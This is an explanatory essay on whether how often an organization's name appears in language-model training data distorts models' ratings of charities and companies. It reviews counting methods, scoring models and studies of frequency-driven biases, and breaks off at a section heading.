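# Does fame raise an organization's rank? Name frequency in training data and language-model ratings of charities and companies

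## What name frequency could do to a model's ranking of organizations

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, will rate or rank charities, companies and universities when asked. They learn about these organizations mostly from huge amounts of text, in which some names appear millions of times and others only a few times. If frequent mention by itself raises an organization's rank, the advice a donor gets from a chatbot partly reflects fame. If frequent mention only gives the model more to learn from, the concern is instead that the model has less information about rarely mentioned organizations.

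The question matters somewhat in practice for charities. *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap* (Dunckelman and Pfeifer, October 2026) argues that AI is narrowing the routes by which donors find nonprofits worth supporting. *Answer engine optimisation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an hour-long test that its two writers ran in January 2026. They put a typical donor's questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its fit with evidence-based charity recommendations. Answers about "the best charities in the world" averaged 4.3, and the chatbots reliably named the Against Malaria Foundation, which the charity evaluator GiveWell has long recommended. Answers about "the best non-profits in Africa" averaged 2.2. All three chatbots gave long lists of the continent's largest non-profits, and Gemini and Grok conflated "best" with "largest".

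The scores were subjective, and the answers drew on web pages as well as on training (a single page dominated ChatGPT's African list), so the test can't isolate what the models had learned beforehand. Suppose a donor asks a model to choose between a household-name charity and a small one that an evaluator rates higher, and the model picks the household name. The donor can't tell from the answer whether the name alone decided it, the model had almost no information about the small charity, or the model had plenty of information but its answer reflected a different idea of "good" from the evaluator's.

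### Why a few names supply most of the mentions

In pretraining, by far the largest stage of building a language model, the model receives passages of text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). After each batch, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers don't enter a record on the Red Cross, so whatever the model can produce about it comes from many of these small adjustments, and most of the relevant ones come from passages that mention the Red Cross.

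Developers then train the model on much smaller sets of example conversations and preferred answers, which shape its manner and its readiness to give opinions. For Olmo 3, a model with public training data, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists about 4 terabytes of pretraining text, 3 gigabytes of example conversations and less than 1 gigabyte of preference data.

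An organization's *pretraining exposure*, or name frequency, is the number of times its name, including any alternative names, appears in a model's training text. Its *prominence* is how well known it is, which researchers usually estimate with a measure such as Wikipedia page views. The two tend to rise together. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) counted names in an open training corpus and found that a model's judgments of popularity closely follow exposure. However, a model could judge popularity very accurately without fame affecting its judgments of merit.

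Training text names some organizations far more often than others. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes web-scale training text as following a steep power law, a distribution in which a few items occur very often and most occur rarely. In the textbook version, the second most common name occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If mentions of 1,000 charities followed this pattern exactly, the ten best known would get 39% of mentions, while the bottom 500, part of the *long tail* of rarely mentioned names, would share about 9%. The imbalance can arise without anyone intending it, because journalists write about organizations that readers recognize and later pages copy names from earlier ones.

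Even reference works that try to be broad contain much more information about some entities than others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorts a random set of entities (people, places, organizations and so on) by the number of statements about each in Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. Of these entities, 62% have fewer than 20 statements, and only 5% have 50 or more. A small local charity presumably has no entry.

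### Direct scores and pairwise comparison

The simplest way to get a ranking from a model is to ask it to score each organization. Mozafari and colleagues asked for a popularity estimate from 0 to 1000 three times for each name and averaged the answers. The same prompt would rate charities if "impact" replaced "popularity". Direct scoring takes only one question per organization per repetition, but nothing keeps the scale consistent. A model may give nearly everything a 7 or an 8, or score more strictly at one end of a long list than at the other. *From Weights to Words* (2026), whose system offers direct scoring as one of two methods, reserves it for quick tests for this reason.

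In *pairwise comparison*, the model chooses between two organizations at a time, and the researcher computes a ranking from the choices. At the UK AI Security Institute, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) used this method on five leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. They asked which of two entities has "the most positive impact on the world" for all 2,556 pairs among 72 possible recipients of donations, and repeated each pair five times. The number of prompts grows roughly with the square of the number of names. Mozafari and colleagues estimated that 5,000 names of each type would take about 750 million prompts, and cut the number of names to 400.

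Forced choices are worth the extra work partly because they get models to answer at all. Developers train models to stay neutral on questions of value, and a forced choice gets past much of that reticence, as *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, explains. But the choices depend on which name comes first, so researchers usually ask each question in both orders. *From Weights to Words* keeps only the judgments that stay the same when the names are swapped. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), which compares ways of running a hospital emergency department, adds a term for presentation order to its statistical model.

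To turn choices into scores, researchers commonly fit the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every organization a number *s* and assumes that the chance of the model picking A over B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A over B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Say a model picks a household-name charity over a small one in 15 trials out of 20. The odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. If the model also picks the small charity over a local museum in 12 trials out of 20, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is about 0.41. Adding the gaps puts the household-name charity's score about 1.5 above the museum's, so the formula predicts that the model would pick the charity over the museum in 82% of trials, even though the two were never compared directly.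 When every pair has been compared, the observed gaps don't add up exactly, so the fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same curve on a different scale, where a 400-point difference means odds of ten to one. Slama and colleagues used a simplified form in which every entity starts at 1500 and is updated once per round, gaining 32 points for each win beyond the expected number. Because all entities start level, each is expected to win half its comparisons, so the rating amounts to a count of wins. An entity that won all 71 of its comparisons would finish at 2636.

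The choice of method makes little difference for these models. Slama and colleagues also had each model rank 36 of the entities in a single list, and the two orders agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 (1 would mean the same order). However, *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews evidence that models often choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and that this happens more when the items are close in quality. Bradley–Terry will rank or tie three such items without showing that the choices were inconsistent.

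A Bradley–Terry gap depends on both how much better one organization looks to the model and how consistently the model picks it. Two charities could both seem slightly better to a model than the same benchmark charity, yet have very different gaps. If the model picks the first over the benchmark in 19 of 20 trials and the second in 13 of 20, the gaps are 2.94 and 0.62. If models answer more consistently about familiar names, those names will spread toward the top and bottom of the ranking and obscure ones will bunch in the middle, even if the models don't favor familiar names.

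### Rating, confidence and knowledge effects

Frequency could therefore act on a ranking in several ways, which are easy to run together.

A *rating effect* is a higher score that an organization gets because its name appears often in the training data, with its quality held fixed. The web's many lists of "top charities" could plausibly cause one. These lists are full of familiar names, so a model is likely to follow the words "best charity" with a familiar name, whatever that charity's merits.

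A *confidence effect* occurs when a frequent name makes a model's verdict on an organization firmer or more repeatable, but not more or less favorable. A much-discussed bank with a bad reputation would get a low score every time, while an unknown bank might get a 4 one time and a 7 the next.

A *knowledge effect* occurs when a model judges an organization more accurately because it learned more facts from frequent mentions. Of the three effects, this one has the best general evidence, though the tests used factual questions, not ratings. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia text in which they had labeled every mention of an entity they could find. The models correctly answered 7.4% of a standard set of factual questions, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occur together in the text. The effect isn't uniform across models.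 In *Beyond Questions*, Llama 4 Scout recalled almost nothing about entities at any level of popularity, and its precision hardly changed with popularity.

Knowledge and confidence tend to rise together, which makes them hard to separate, but a model can also be confident and wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts the subjects of factual questions into three groups by Wikipedia page views. Between the least and the most viewed group, correct recall rises from 5% to 52% of answers. Wrong answers based on a real association with the subject also rise, from 1% to 14%, and the model's internal activity when it gives them resembles its activity during correct recall. Wrong answers with no such basis fall from 94% to 34%. For a charity, the parallel would be a model that was trained on many fundraising appeals calling the charity "transparent" and "efficient", and is confidently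 wrong about its accounts.

The effects make different predictions about two kinds of organization, one famous and bad, the other obscure and good.

| | Famous, bad organization | Obscure, good organization |
|---|---|---|
| Rating effect | Score too high | Score too low beside famous rivals |
| Confidence effect | Same verdict on every run, high or low | Verdict varies from run to run |
| Knowledge effect | Score correctly low | Score near whatever the model gives an unknown name |

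An obscure good organization is a poor test for distinguishing a rating effect from a knowledge effect, because either would place it too low. With a knowledge effect, this happens because the model lacks the information to tell that the organization is good. An invented example shows how missing information alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model gives 6 out of 10 to a charity it has no information about, and moves from there toward the score the charity deserves, as far as its information allows. A household name deserves 7, and the model moves nine-tenths of the way, so it gives the charity 6.9. A small charity deserves 9, but the model moves only a fifth of the way, so it gives the charity 6.6. The better charity ranks lower even though the model added no points for fame.

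If the household name instead deserves a 3, the same rule gives it 3.3, far below the small charity, whereas a rating effect would push its score up. Because the two explanations predict different scores for famous organizations that deserve low ones, a study that samples only respected organizations will have trouble telling them apart. A single score can't show the confidence effect, so the researcher has to repeat the question and look at the spread of the scores.

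### What else comes with a famous name

Name frequency isn't randomly assigned, so a correlation between mentions and scores is weak evidence that mentions affect scores, because of what statisticians call confounding. Many of the other properties that affect how often people write about an organization also affect the score it deserves or the score a model would give it anyway.

Quality, scandal and age can each affect both how often an organization is named and how a model rates it. Good work draws coverage, so a model that judged quality perfectly and ignored fame would still score famous organizations higher on average. Scandal increases mentions of a charity but gives readers and models a reason to rate it lower, so in a sample with enough scandals, a real effect of name frequency on ratings could disappear from the raw correlation. Older organizations have had more years to collect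 mentions, and they may also be better on average because bad organizations sometimes close before they get old.

Size is hard to control for because it raises name frequency and may also be a merit, depending on the rater's standard. A large charity employs more people, buys more advertising and appears in more news stories, all of which put its name into text. A rater who cares about stable finances may count size in a charity's favor, while one who cares about what the next dollar achieves may ignore it. So a researcher who compares only organizations of equal size to remove this influence may also remove some real differences in quality.

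Expert endorsement is a confounder because it can increase both how often a charity is named and how favorably it is described. When GiveWell recommends a charity, other people write pages that name the charity and call it effective. *Answer engine optimisation* attributes the chatbots' good answers about the "best" charities to GiveWell's steady presence in training data and citations. If that explanation is right, a model that ranks the Against Malaria Foundation highly is repeating GiveWell's conclusion, rather than responding to the charity's fame or evaluating malaria nets. Its agreement with GiveWell therefore doesn't independently confirm either one's judgment.

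That example also shows that the content of the mentions matters as well as their number. The clearest measurement of this comes from politics, where Ceron and colleagues compared training text with model answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. They scored the text on each issue by subtracting the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and dividing by the total of the two. Dividing removes the effect of volume, so 60 documents for and 40 against score 0.2, as do 6,000 for and 4,000 against. These scores correlated at 0.88 with the stances the models expressed. If organizations behave like policy issues, the balance of praise and criticism would account for much of a model's rating, and the number of mentions would account for less than one might expect. This is very uncertain, because the study covers only policies, its result is a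 correlation, and it did not test whether volume adds anything once balance is known.

### What expert ratings measure

Showing that a model rates a famous charity too high requires a standard for comparison, usually an *expert rating*, which is an outside judgment of an organization by a stated method. These methods differ so much that a model's rating can be close to one expert's but far from another's.

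GiveWell estimates cost-effectiveness, or how much good an additional donation does, such as how many deaths it prevents. It recommends only a few charities, and a charity's absence from the list doesn't mean GiveWell judged it a failure. Charity Navigator, an American rating service, scores mainly accountability and finance, and rates far more charities. *Impact ranking database*, a Rethink Priorities feasibility study that Charity Navigator commissioned in 2024, puts the number at over 230,000 and says the existing ratings measure whether an organization seems well run, for example whether it is financially healthy. A hospital foundation with clean accounts and modest results per dollar can score very well on that measure and have no chance of a GiveWell recommendation. If a model ranks the foundation above a small malaria charity, its ranking conflicts with GiveWell's assessment but may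 match Charity Navigator's, so fame need not be the cause.

In some fields, there is no cost-effectiveness ranking to check a model's ranking against. Rethink Priorities looked for a workable definition of impact for arts, culture and humanities charities and did not find one. A model's ranking of museums can still be unstable or swayed by fame, but it can't be tested for accuracy about cost-effectiveness. A model asked about impact also may not carry out an impact evaluation. Rethink Priorities thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do so even when given a charity's website, and no model can do so when it is forced to choose between two names with no other information.

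Standards differ even more for companies. Credit raters judge how likely a company is to repay its debts, while stock analysts judge the return shareholders can expect, which depends on the share price as well as the business. An analyst can admire a famous company but advise clients to sell because she thinks its shares are overpriced. If a model rates the same company excellent, that doesn't contradict her advice. A researcher who counted the two ratings as a disagreement and blamed the company's fame would be mistaking a difference in what was judged for an effect of fame.

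## Counting organization names in open training data

Testing for any of these effects requires counting how often each organization's name appears in a model's training text. Most developers keep that text private, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the text used to train its Olmo models. Mozafari and colleagues used it for the most direct measurement so far. They indexed 7.4 trillion tokens, counted the names of thousands of organizations, and compared the counts with two Olmo models' judgments of how popular the organizations are.

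### How to count a name in trillions of words

Reading the whole text once per name is too slow. In *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), He, He and colleagues looked up 100 names in Dolma, an earlier Olmo corpus. A plain text search took 20 hours on 64 processors, while an indexed search took 20 minutes.

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe the kind of index that Mozafari and colleagues used. It lists every position in the text, sorted in dictionary order by the words that begin there. All the places where "Oxfam" begins are therefore next to each other, and the program counts them by finding the first and last and subtracting. It finds each by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, so each search takes about 40 steps for a trillion positions. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The main drawback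 is the index's size, which is 7 bytes per token, or about 50 terabytes for the Olmo text.

Mozafari and colleagues drew 5,000 random organizations from Wikidata, along with their listed aliases. Some aliases, such as "us" for the United States, commonly refer to something else, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4.1 discard them. The researchers then counted each name together with its remaining aliases and kept only the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent organizations. They did the same for people, places, artworks and products.

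OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B were trained on the same text but have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each model judged popularity both by scoring organizations directly and by comparing them in pairs. In the comparisons, it gave a short justification for each choice, and the majority of three answers decided each pair. The study's total of 4.8 million prompts is consistent with asking about every pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first name shouldn't distort the Bradley–Terry scores much.

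### What the organization figures show

The table gives the rank correlation (Spearman's) between exposure and each of the other measures of an organization's popularity. A value of 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Correlation with exposure | All 400 organizations | 200 rarest | 200 most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.732 | 0.119 | 0.280 |
| 7B model, direct scores | 0.593 | 0.269 | 0.080 |
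| 7B model, pairwise choices | 0.748 | 0.304 | 0.337 |
| 32B model, direct scores | 0.761 | 0.283 | 0.369 |
| 32B model, pairwise choices | 0.784 | 0.378 | 0.427 |

The 32B model's pairwise choices follow the counts most closely in every column. The smaller model's results depend heavily on the question format. Among the most frequent organizations, its direct scores are almost unrelated to the counts (0.080), while its pairwise choices follow them more closely (0.337).

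The prompts asked about popularity, not quality, so these results are not evidence that name frequency affects quality ratings. A well-informed person would also judge popularity by how often she had come across each name, so a model that follows exposure here is doing the task well. But a model can favor frequent names only if it retains some trace of their frequency, and the study shows that these models do, even among organizations that are all rare. Because the study is correlational, training runs with altered name frequencies would better test whether exposure causes the judgments.

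The overall correlation of 0.784 looks strong largely because the researchers drew every organization from the top 4% or the bottom 4% by count. A measure that placed all 200 frequent organizations above all 200 rare ones but ordered each group at random would have a correlation of 0.75 with exposure, because the gap between the two groups accounts for three-quarters of the variation in ranks from 1 to 400. A model could therefore come close to 0.784 just by distinguishing multinationals from village sports clubs.

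Dropping the middle also inflates real but moderate correlations. If exposure (on a logarithmic scale) and a model's scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.5 across all 5,000 organizations, keeping only the two extremes would raise the rank correlation to about 0.74. The figures within each group understate the correlation, because organizations with similar counts are hard to put in order and, among the rarest, a gap of a few mentions may be chance. The correlation across an ordinary sample of organizations probably lies between the within-group and overall figures. For rankings of charities, the within-group figures are often more relevant, since a donor with a shortlist is usually not choosing between the Red Cross and a charity that almost nobody has written about.

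### Do the models follow mentions more than fame?

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments align more closely with exposure than with popularity on Wikipedia. To support this, they would need to show that the judgments correlate more strongly with exposure than with page views, but they report only the correlation with exposure. They compare that correlation, 0.784 for the 32B model, with the 0.732 correlation between page views and exposure. This comparison shows only that the model's judgments predict exposure slightly better than page views do.

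The model's judgments correlate with exposure at 0.784, and page views correlate with exposure at 0.732. Given those figures, the missing correlation between judgments and page views could lie anywhere from about 0.15 to above 0.99. It would be about 0.57 if the two were related only through exposure, and the conclusion would then be right. But near the top of the range, the model would be reproducing Wikipedia's order almost exactly, which would make the conclusion wrong. The researchers have released their data, so anyone could calculate the correlation.

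The within-group figures fit the paper's interpretation somewhat better, though they have the same gap. Among rare organizations, the 32B model's choices correlate with exposure at 0.378 and with page views at only 0.119. With 200 organizations, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the difference is probably not due to chance. The difference among frequent organizations, 0.427 against 0.280, is less certain.

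### Names that are hard to count

All of these correlations depend on the counts, and organizations are harder to count than countries. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) adds up mentions of "U.S.A.", "United States" and "the U.S.", few of which refer to anything else. Many organizations' names are also ordinary words or phrases. "Target" is an American retailer and a common word in headings. "Shell" is an oil company and a type of computer program, and nearly 7% of the main Olmo 3 training mix is code. "Save the Children" is a charity and a slogan.

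Infini-gram matches tokens regardless of meaning. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* explains that a search for "a" counts only the separate word, not every letter "a". A search for "Shell" should therefore mostly skip "Shelley". Capital letters help separate "Target" from "target", except in headlines or at the start of a sentence, but a search for "Oxfam" can miss "OXFAM". *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index of raw characters, which allows more flexible searches but would also find "Shell" inside "Shelley".

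A researcher could try to remove false matches by requiring a second word nearby, such as "retailer" within 100 tokens of "Target". However, when a term has more than 50,000 matches, infini-gram by default estimates the number of these paired matches from a random subset of documents, and the estimate can be zero even for two common words. The correction is therefore least accurate for very frequent names, which are likely to have the most false matches.

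Gottesman and colleagues searched Wikipedia text for 1,000 entities and had a language model judge whether each passage found was about the entity. When they searched for the exact main name and matched capitals, precision (the share of correct passages) fell to 84% as they retrieved more passages. When they ignored capitals and added every alias in Wikidata, it fell to 27%. They give the example of "Buffalo", which can be a city, a football team or an animal. Precision was above 97% when they used software that identifies the entity behind each mention from context. That software took five days on eight high-end processors to label 3.6 billion tokens, and at that rate the Olmo text would take about 28 years.

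Mozafari and colleagues' alias filter should remove many of the worst errors, but they describe no similar check on an organization's main name. An obscure organization called "Phoenix" would be credited with every mention of the city in Arizona and would land among the 200 "most frequent" organizations. Sorting by raw counts tends to put such names near the top. This could help explain another result in their table. Among the most frequent entities, page views correlate with exposure at 0.701 for places and 0.557 for people, but at only 0.280 for organizations and 0.160 for artworks, whose titles are often everyday words. The pattern may have other causes.

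Shared names could also explain part of why the models' popularity ratings appear to track exposure more closely than page views. The prompts supplied names and aliases without descriptions, so a model could interpret "Phoenix" as the city and rate it very popular. That rating would match the exposure count, which mentions of the city also inflate, while page views for the obscure organization's own article would stay low.

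Counts can also be too low because searches miss mentions. For example, a search for "Médecins Sans Frontières" misses "Doctors Without Borders" and "MSF". Acronyms are often ambiguous (IRC is the International Rescue Committee, but also an old internet chat system), so a strict filter will discard many of them and undercount organizations that people know mainly by their initials. Name searches also miss references such as "the charity" and "the company". Adding the counts for "Save the Children" and "Save the Children International" would count some mentions twice, because the longer name contains the shorter one. Mozafari and colleagues write that Infini-gram prevents this, but the tool's documentation, which explains how to search for either of two names, doesn't describe how to handle overlapping ones.

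Even a perfect count of an organization's aliases may not be the right number for predicting a model's behavior, because the model may not recall under one name what it learned under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models the same factual questions about the same entities under different names. In a preliminary test on one model, Pythia-12B, switching from the main name to an alternative changed whether the answer was right in about 24% of cases. Abbreviations were especially difficult, and models often answered differently for "NYT" and "The New York Times".

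Nishida and colleagues also checked whether accuracy depends on mentions of the particular name or on mentions of the entity under any name. For main names, accuracy depended on the total. The name's own frequency had almost no correlation with Pythia-12B's accuracy after controlling for the total (−0.009), while the total had a small correlation after controlling for the name's frequency (0.148). For alternative names, both had some predictive value. Adding up aliases is therefore reasonable when a study uses each organization's usual name, but more questionable when it uses an acronym. Mozafari and colleagues reduced this problem by including aliases in their prompts.

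Some mentions could refer to more than one organization. A count for "Red Cross" includes the American Red Cross, the British Red Cross and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which have separate budgets and may deserve separate ratings. A company's stock exchange name may also be rarer than its everyday name. Financial analysts rate Alphabet, for example, but most people write about Google. Counting only "Alphabet" gives a modest number, some of it from texts about letters, while adding "Google" brings in many uses of the word as a verb. Neither number is clearly wrong, because a model's rating of Alphabet presumably draws on what the model learned about Google.

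### Copied pages

A press release that 1,500 websites copy could count once or 1,500 times. The relevant number is how many copies the model trained on, which depends on the developer. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing exact copies of web pages, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across pages, which cut the web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The developers then repeated pages that a classifier rated as high quality. The press release would be reduced to one copy, which might then be repeated a few times if the classifier rated it highly.

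Another developer might weight the same release differently. *K2-V2* (2025), which documents another open model, treats wide copying as an indirect sign of quality. The model's developers gave web documents with over 1,000 duplicates a weight of 10, compared with 3 for those with two to five. An organization with a large press office would gain more exposure under this policy than under Olmo's, even if both developers started from the same web pages.

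The filtering also affects which organizations get counted. The Olmo developers kept only web pages with English text and collected nothing after 2024, so a charity known mainly to Portuguese speakers could be famous in Brazil but rarely appear in this corpus. Mozafari and colleagues indexed the final training mix, so their counts already reflect the removals and repetitions. The mix differs slightly from the 32B model's training data, because the developers stopped that model's main training stage with about 7% of the mix left.

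### Page views as a substitute for counts

Researchers who can't see the training text usually estimate exposure from Wikipedia page views, as *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* does. Mozafari and colleagues' table is a useful test of this practice. They totaled each article's views from July 2015, when the statistics begin, to the end of 2024, when the Olmo text ends. For organizations, the overall correlation between page views and name frequency is 0.732, so page views can separate very frequent names from very rare ones. The correlations within the two groups are only 0.119 and 0.280, so page views are a poor guide to the order inside either group. For places and people, page views work much better among frequent names but no better among rare ones, where the correlations are close to zero.

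Page views measure what people read, but exposure depends on how often people write an organization's name. *Wikipedia Page View Reflects Web Search Trend* (2015) found that monthly views of heavily read articles rise and fall with web searches, with an average correlation of 0.72. A scandal may bring a charity a burst of readers, while a charity named on the websites of thousands of partner organizations may attract very few. Some organizations in Wikidata also have no English Wikipedia article. Mozafari and colleagues attribute the low figure for rare organizations to unreliable page views, but errors in the name counts would also lower it.

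Counting mentions in Wikipedia's text isn't a good alternative, since encyclopedia pages make up only 0.04% of the main Olmo 3 mix. Total mentions may also not be the most informative count. Gottesman and colleagues compared several predictors of whether a model answers a factual question correctly. The best was the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer, ahead of page views and mentions of the subject alone. For a charity's reputation, the equivalent might be the number of passages that name the charity and discuss its results.

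### Models with private training data

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can count names in the training data of ChatGPT or Gemini. But large developers draw heavily on the public web, so a name common in one corpus is probably common in the others. A study by He and colleagues found some evidence for this by testing how name frequency affects models' answers. OLMo2-32B confirmed 71% of true marriages when the question put a very frequent name first and a rare one second, but only 45% when the order was reversed. Name counts from Dolma also predicted this kind of asymmetry in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training data is undisclosed.

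This evidence mostly concerns very common and very rare names. The frequent names in the test appeared over 100,000 times in Dolma and the rarest under 1,000 times, and the asymmetry shrank as the rarer name became more common. He and colleagues found that roughly two-thirds of the English-named entities in a large subset of Wikidata appear fewer than 1,000 times in Dolma, and only about 5% appear more than 100,000 times. Open counts can therefore be used to identify fairly reliably which of these broad bands an organization belongs to in a closed model's training data, but they are much less informative about its position within the band.

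Anyone can get such counts for free. Infini-gram covers several open corpora and counts 2,349,754 mentions of "University of Washington" in one of them, RedPajama. infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* provides counts from a 2025 collection of web pages, which is closer in date to recent models. If one charity's name is several times as common as another's in every open corpus, the same is probably true in a closed one, but if the order varies between open corpora, there is little basis for a guess.

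Researchers can also estimate counts from the model itself if it is one that anyone can download. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that when two terms often occur together in training, a simple linear formula can usually reproduce the model's internal step from one to the other, such as from John Lennon to the Beatles. They trained a program to predict name counts from how well such formulas fit an Olmo model, then tested it on another model, GPT-J, whose training data they could check. The estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they trained the program on GPT-J and tested it on Olmo, the figures were 49% and 41%.

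Some of the estimates were far off. The name "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the program estimated 5,826 when it used the link from Prince William to his mother and 131 when it used the link from Prince Harry. Errors of this size would hide most differences between charities on a typical shortlist. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini don't provide. For those models, counts from open training data can support the claim that the Red Cross appears far more often than a village food bank, but they usually can't show which of two mid-sized charities appears more.

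## Comparisons with a known right answer

Questions about size are a better test of whether a model goes by fame than questions about popularity, because the more famous item isn't always the right answer. Brazil is about 15 times as large as France, but France appears about three times as often in the training text of OLMo-2, the generation before Olmo 3. A model asked which country is larger will pick Brazil if it compares areas and France if it goes by fame.

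Across many such pairs, researchers can measure how much a model's answers depend on the truth and how much on fame. This works much less well for "which charity is better?", because experts disagree about the right answers. Size questions therefore give the clearest evidence on whether name frequency distorts comparisons, but that evidence is about attributes such as area and enrollment rather than merit.

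### What small models learn first

Chan, Huang and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters from scratch, which let them control the training data. After every 200 training steps, they asked the model which of two countries was larger, presenting each pair in both orders. They then tried to predict the model's choices, right or wrong, from how often each name had appeared in the training data so far, each country's actual size, and which name came first in the question.

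The method is logistic regression, which in this case has the form

log-odds of picking A over B = b₀ + b₁ · log(mentions of A / mentions of B) + b₂ · log(area of A / area of B)

For France against Brazil, the positive mentions term moves the prediction toward France and the negative area term moves it toward Brazil. The constant b₀ captures any tendency to pick the first or the second name. To measure how much a term matters at a given point in training, the researchers remove it and check how much worse the regression predicts the model's choices. If the full regression predicts 85% of choices and the version without mentions predicts 75%, then the mentions term adds 10 percentage points.

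Models this small don't learn to compare countries from ordinary text alone, so Chan and colleagues added artificial sentences stating which of two countries is larger. They varied the share of these sentences in a training set of about a billion tokens and trained the models for about 7,500 steps.

| Share of artificial sentences | Choices follow name frequency | Choices follow position in the question | Choices follow true area |
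|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Peak at step 200, gone by step 1,000 | To the end of training | Never |
| 0.01% | Same | To the end of training | Never |
| 0.1% | Same | For a short period | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | Never the main influence | Within the first 1,000 steps |

The models went through up to three phases. They first picked the more frequent name, then the name in a certain position, and finally, if they had enough examples, the larger country. Memorizing the artificial sentences doesn't fully explain the last phase, because when the researchers left a random fifth of the pairs out of those sentences, the model's choices on the missing pairs still came to follow true area about as closely.

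Naming countries more equally weakened the frequency phase, but adding more examples of correct comparisons did not. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the artificial sentences at 0.1% and selected passages of ordinary text so that each country appeared about equally often. This made the frequency phase much weaker. When the artificial sentences also named countries equally often, the phase nearly disappeared, and the models learned true areas sooner and followed them more closely. In that version, the most mentioned country appeared 11 times as often as the least mentioned, compared with 6,800 times in the skewed version.

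Because the researchers set the frequencies themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation, but it has two weaknesses. First, the weaker frequency phase is partly unavoidable, because counts that barely differ can't predict much about a model's choices. The faster learning of areas doesn't have this problem. Second, changing how often text mentions a place also changes what the text is about. The more equal version contained less American politics and more about places such as Madagascar, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the results.

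The result was slightly different when the same experiment used people's birth years, with the frequency phase depending more on how often names appeared in the artificial sentences. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary text mentions people much less often than countries. In the small models' training text, the most mentioned country appeared about 166,000 times and the most mentioned person fewer than 10,000 times. Most charities are also rarely mentioned, so if the explanation is right, a fairly small number of pages that directly compare charities, such as "top ten" lists, could have a large influence on how models compare them.

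At the end of training, the models were still more accurate when the larger country was also the more frequently mentioned one. This looks like the counterpart, for size, of frequent mention raising an organization's rating. If frequent mention only added factual knowledge, accuracy should depend mainly on how much the models had learned about the two countries, not on whether the more frequently mentioned one is larger. But a country's mentions and its area correlate at 0.62, so when the more frequently mentioned country is the larger one, the gap in area also tends to be wider and the question easier. The comparison doesn't control for that gap, so it probably overstates the remaining bias.

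### The same phases in OLMo-2

OLMo-2's developers saved copies of their models throughout training, so Chan and colleagues could repeat the analysis on four models trained only on ordinary text. On country area, all four went through a frequency phase and then a position phase. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters stayed in the position phase and finished with 61% and 65% of answers correct, respectively. The 13-billion-parameter model began to follow true area after about 1 trillion tokens and finished at 74%. The 32-billion-parameter model began to do so after about 400 billion tokens and finished at 85%.

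The researchers then gave the largest model nine kinds of comparison, each in two versions, such as "which is larger?" and "which is smaller?". In the first saved copy, made after 9 billion of an eventual 5 trillion training tokens, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's choices in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lower item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. So at this stage the model tended to give the more frequent name whatever the question was, and had not learned that famous things tend to be large. A model that did this with charities would name the more famous one as both the better and the worse of a pair, so asking both questions would reveal the problem.

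Three of the nine comparisons concern universities, the only organizations in the study. The questions are which university has the larger endowment, which has more students and which is younger. To study training before the first saved copy, Chan and colleagues retrained the 1-billion-parameter model for its first 1,000 steps. Name frequency was the best predictor of its answers to all three university questions at every check.

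The 32-billion-parameter model later did better, but not on every question. By the end of the main training stage, it correctly identified the university with more students in both orders for 53% of pairs and was wrong in both orders for 9%. For nearly all the rest, it picked whichever university came first. After 1 trillion tokens, it correctly identified the younger university in both orders for 35% of pairs and was wrong in both for 30%. Its answers were therefore consistent for most pairs, but only slightly more than half of those consistent answers were right. It may have learned wrong dates, or its answers may have depended on another property of the names, such as fame.

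These results are correlational because the researchers didn't alter OLMo-2's training text. They also come from models not yet trained on conversations and preferred answers, and that training could strengthen or weaken the pattern.

### When models contradict their own numbers

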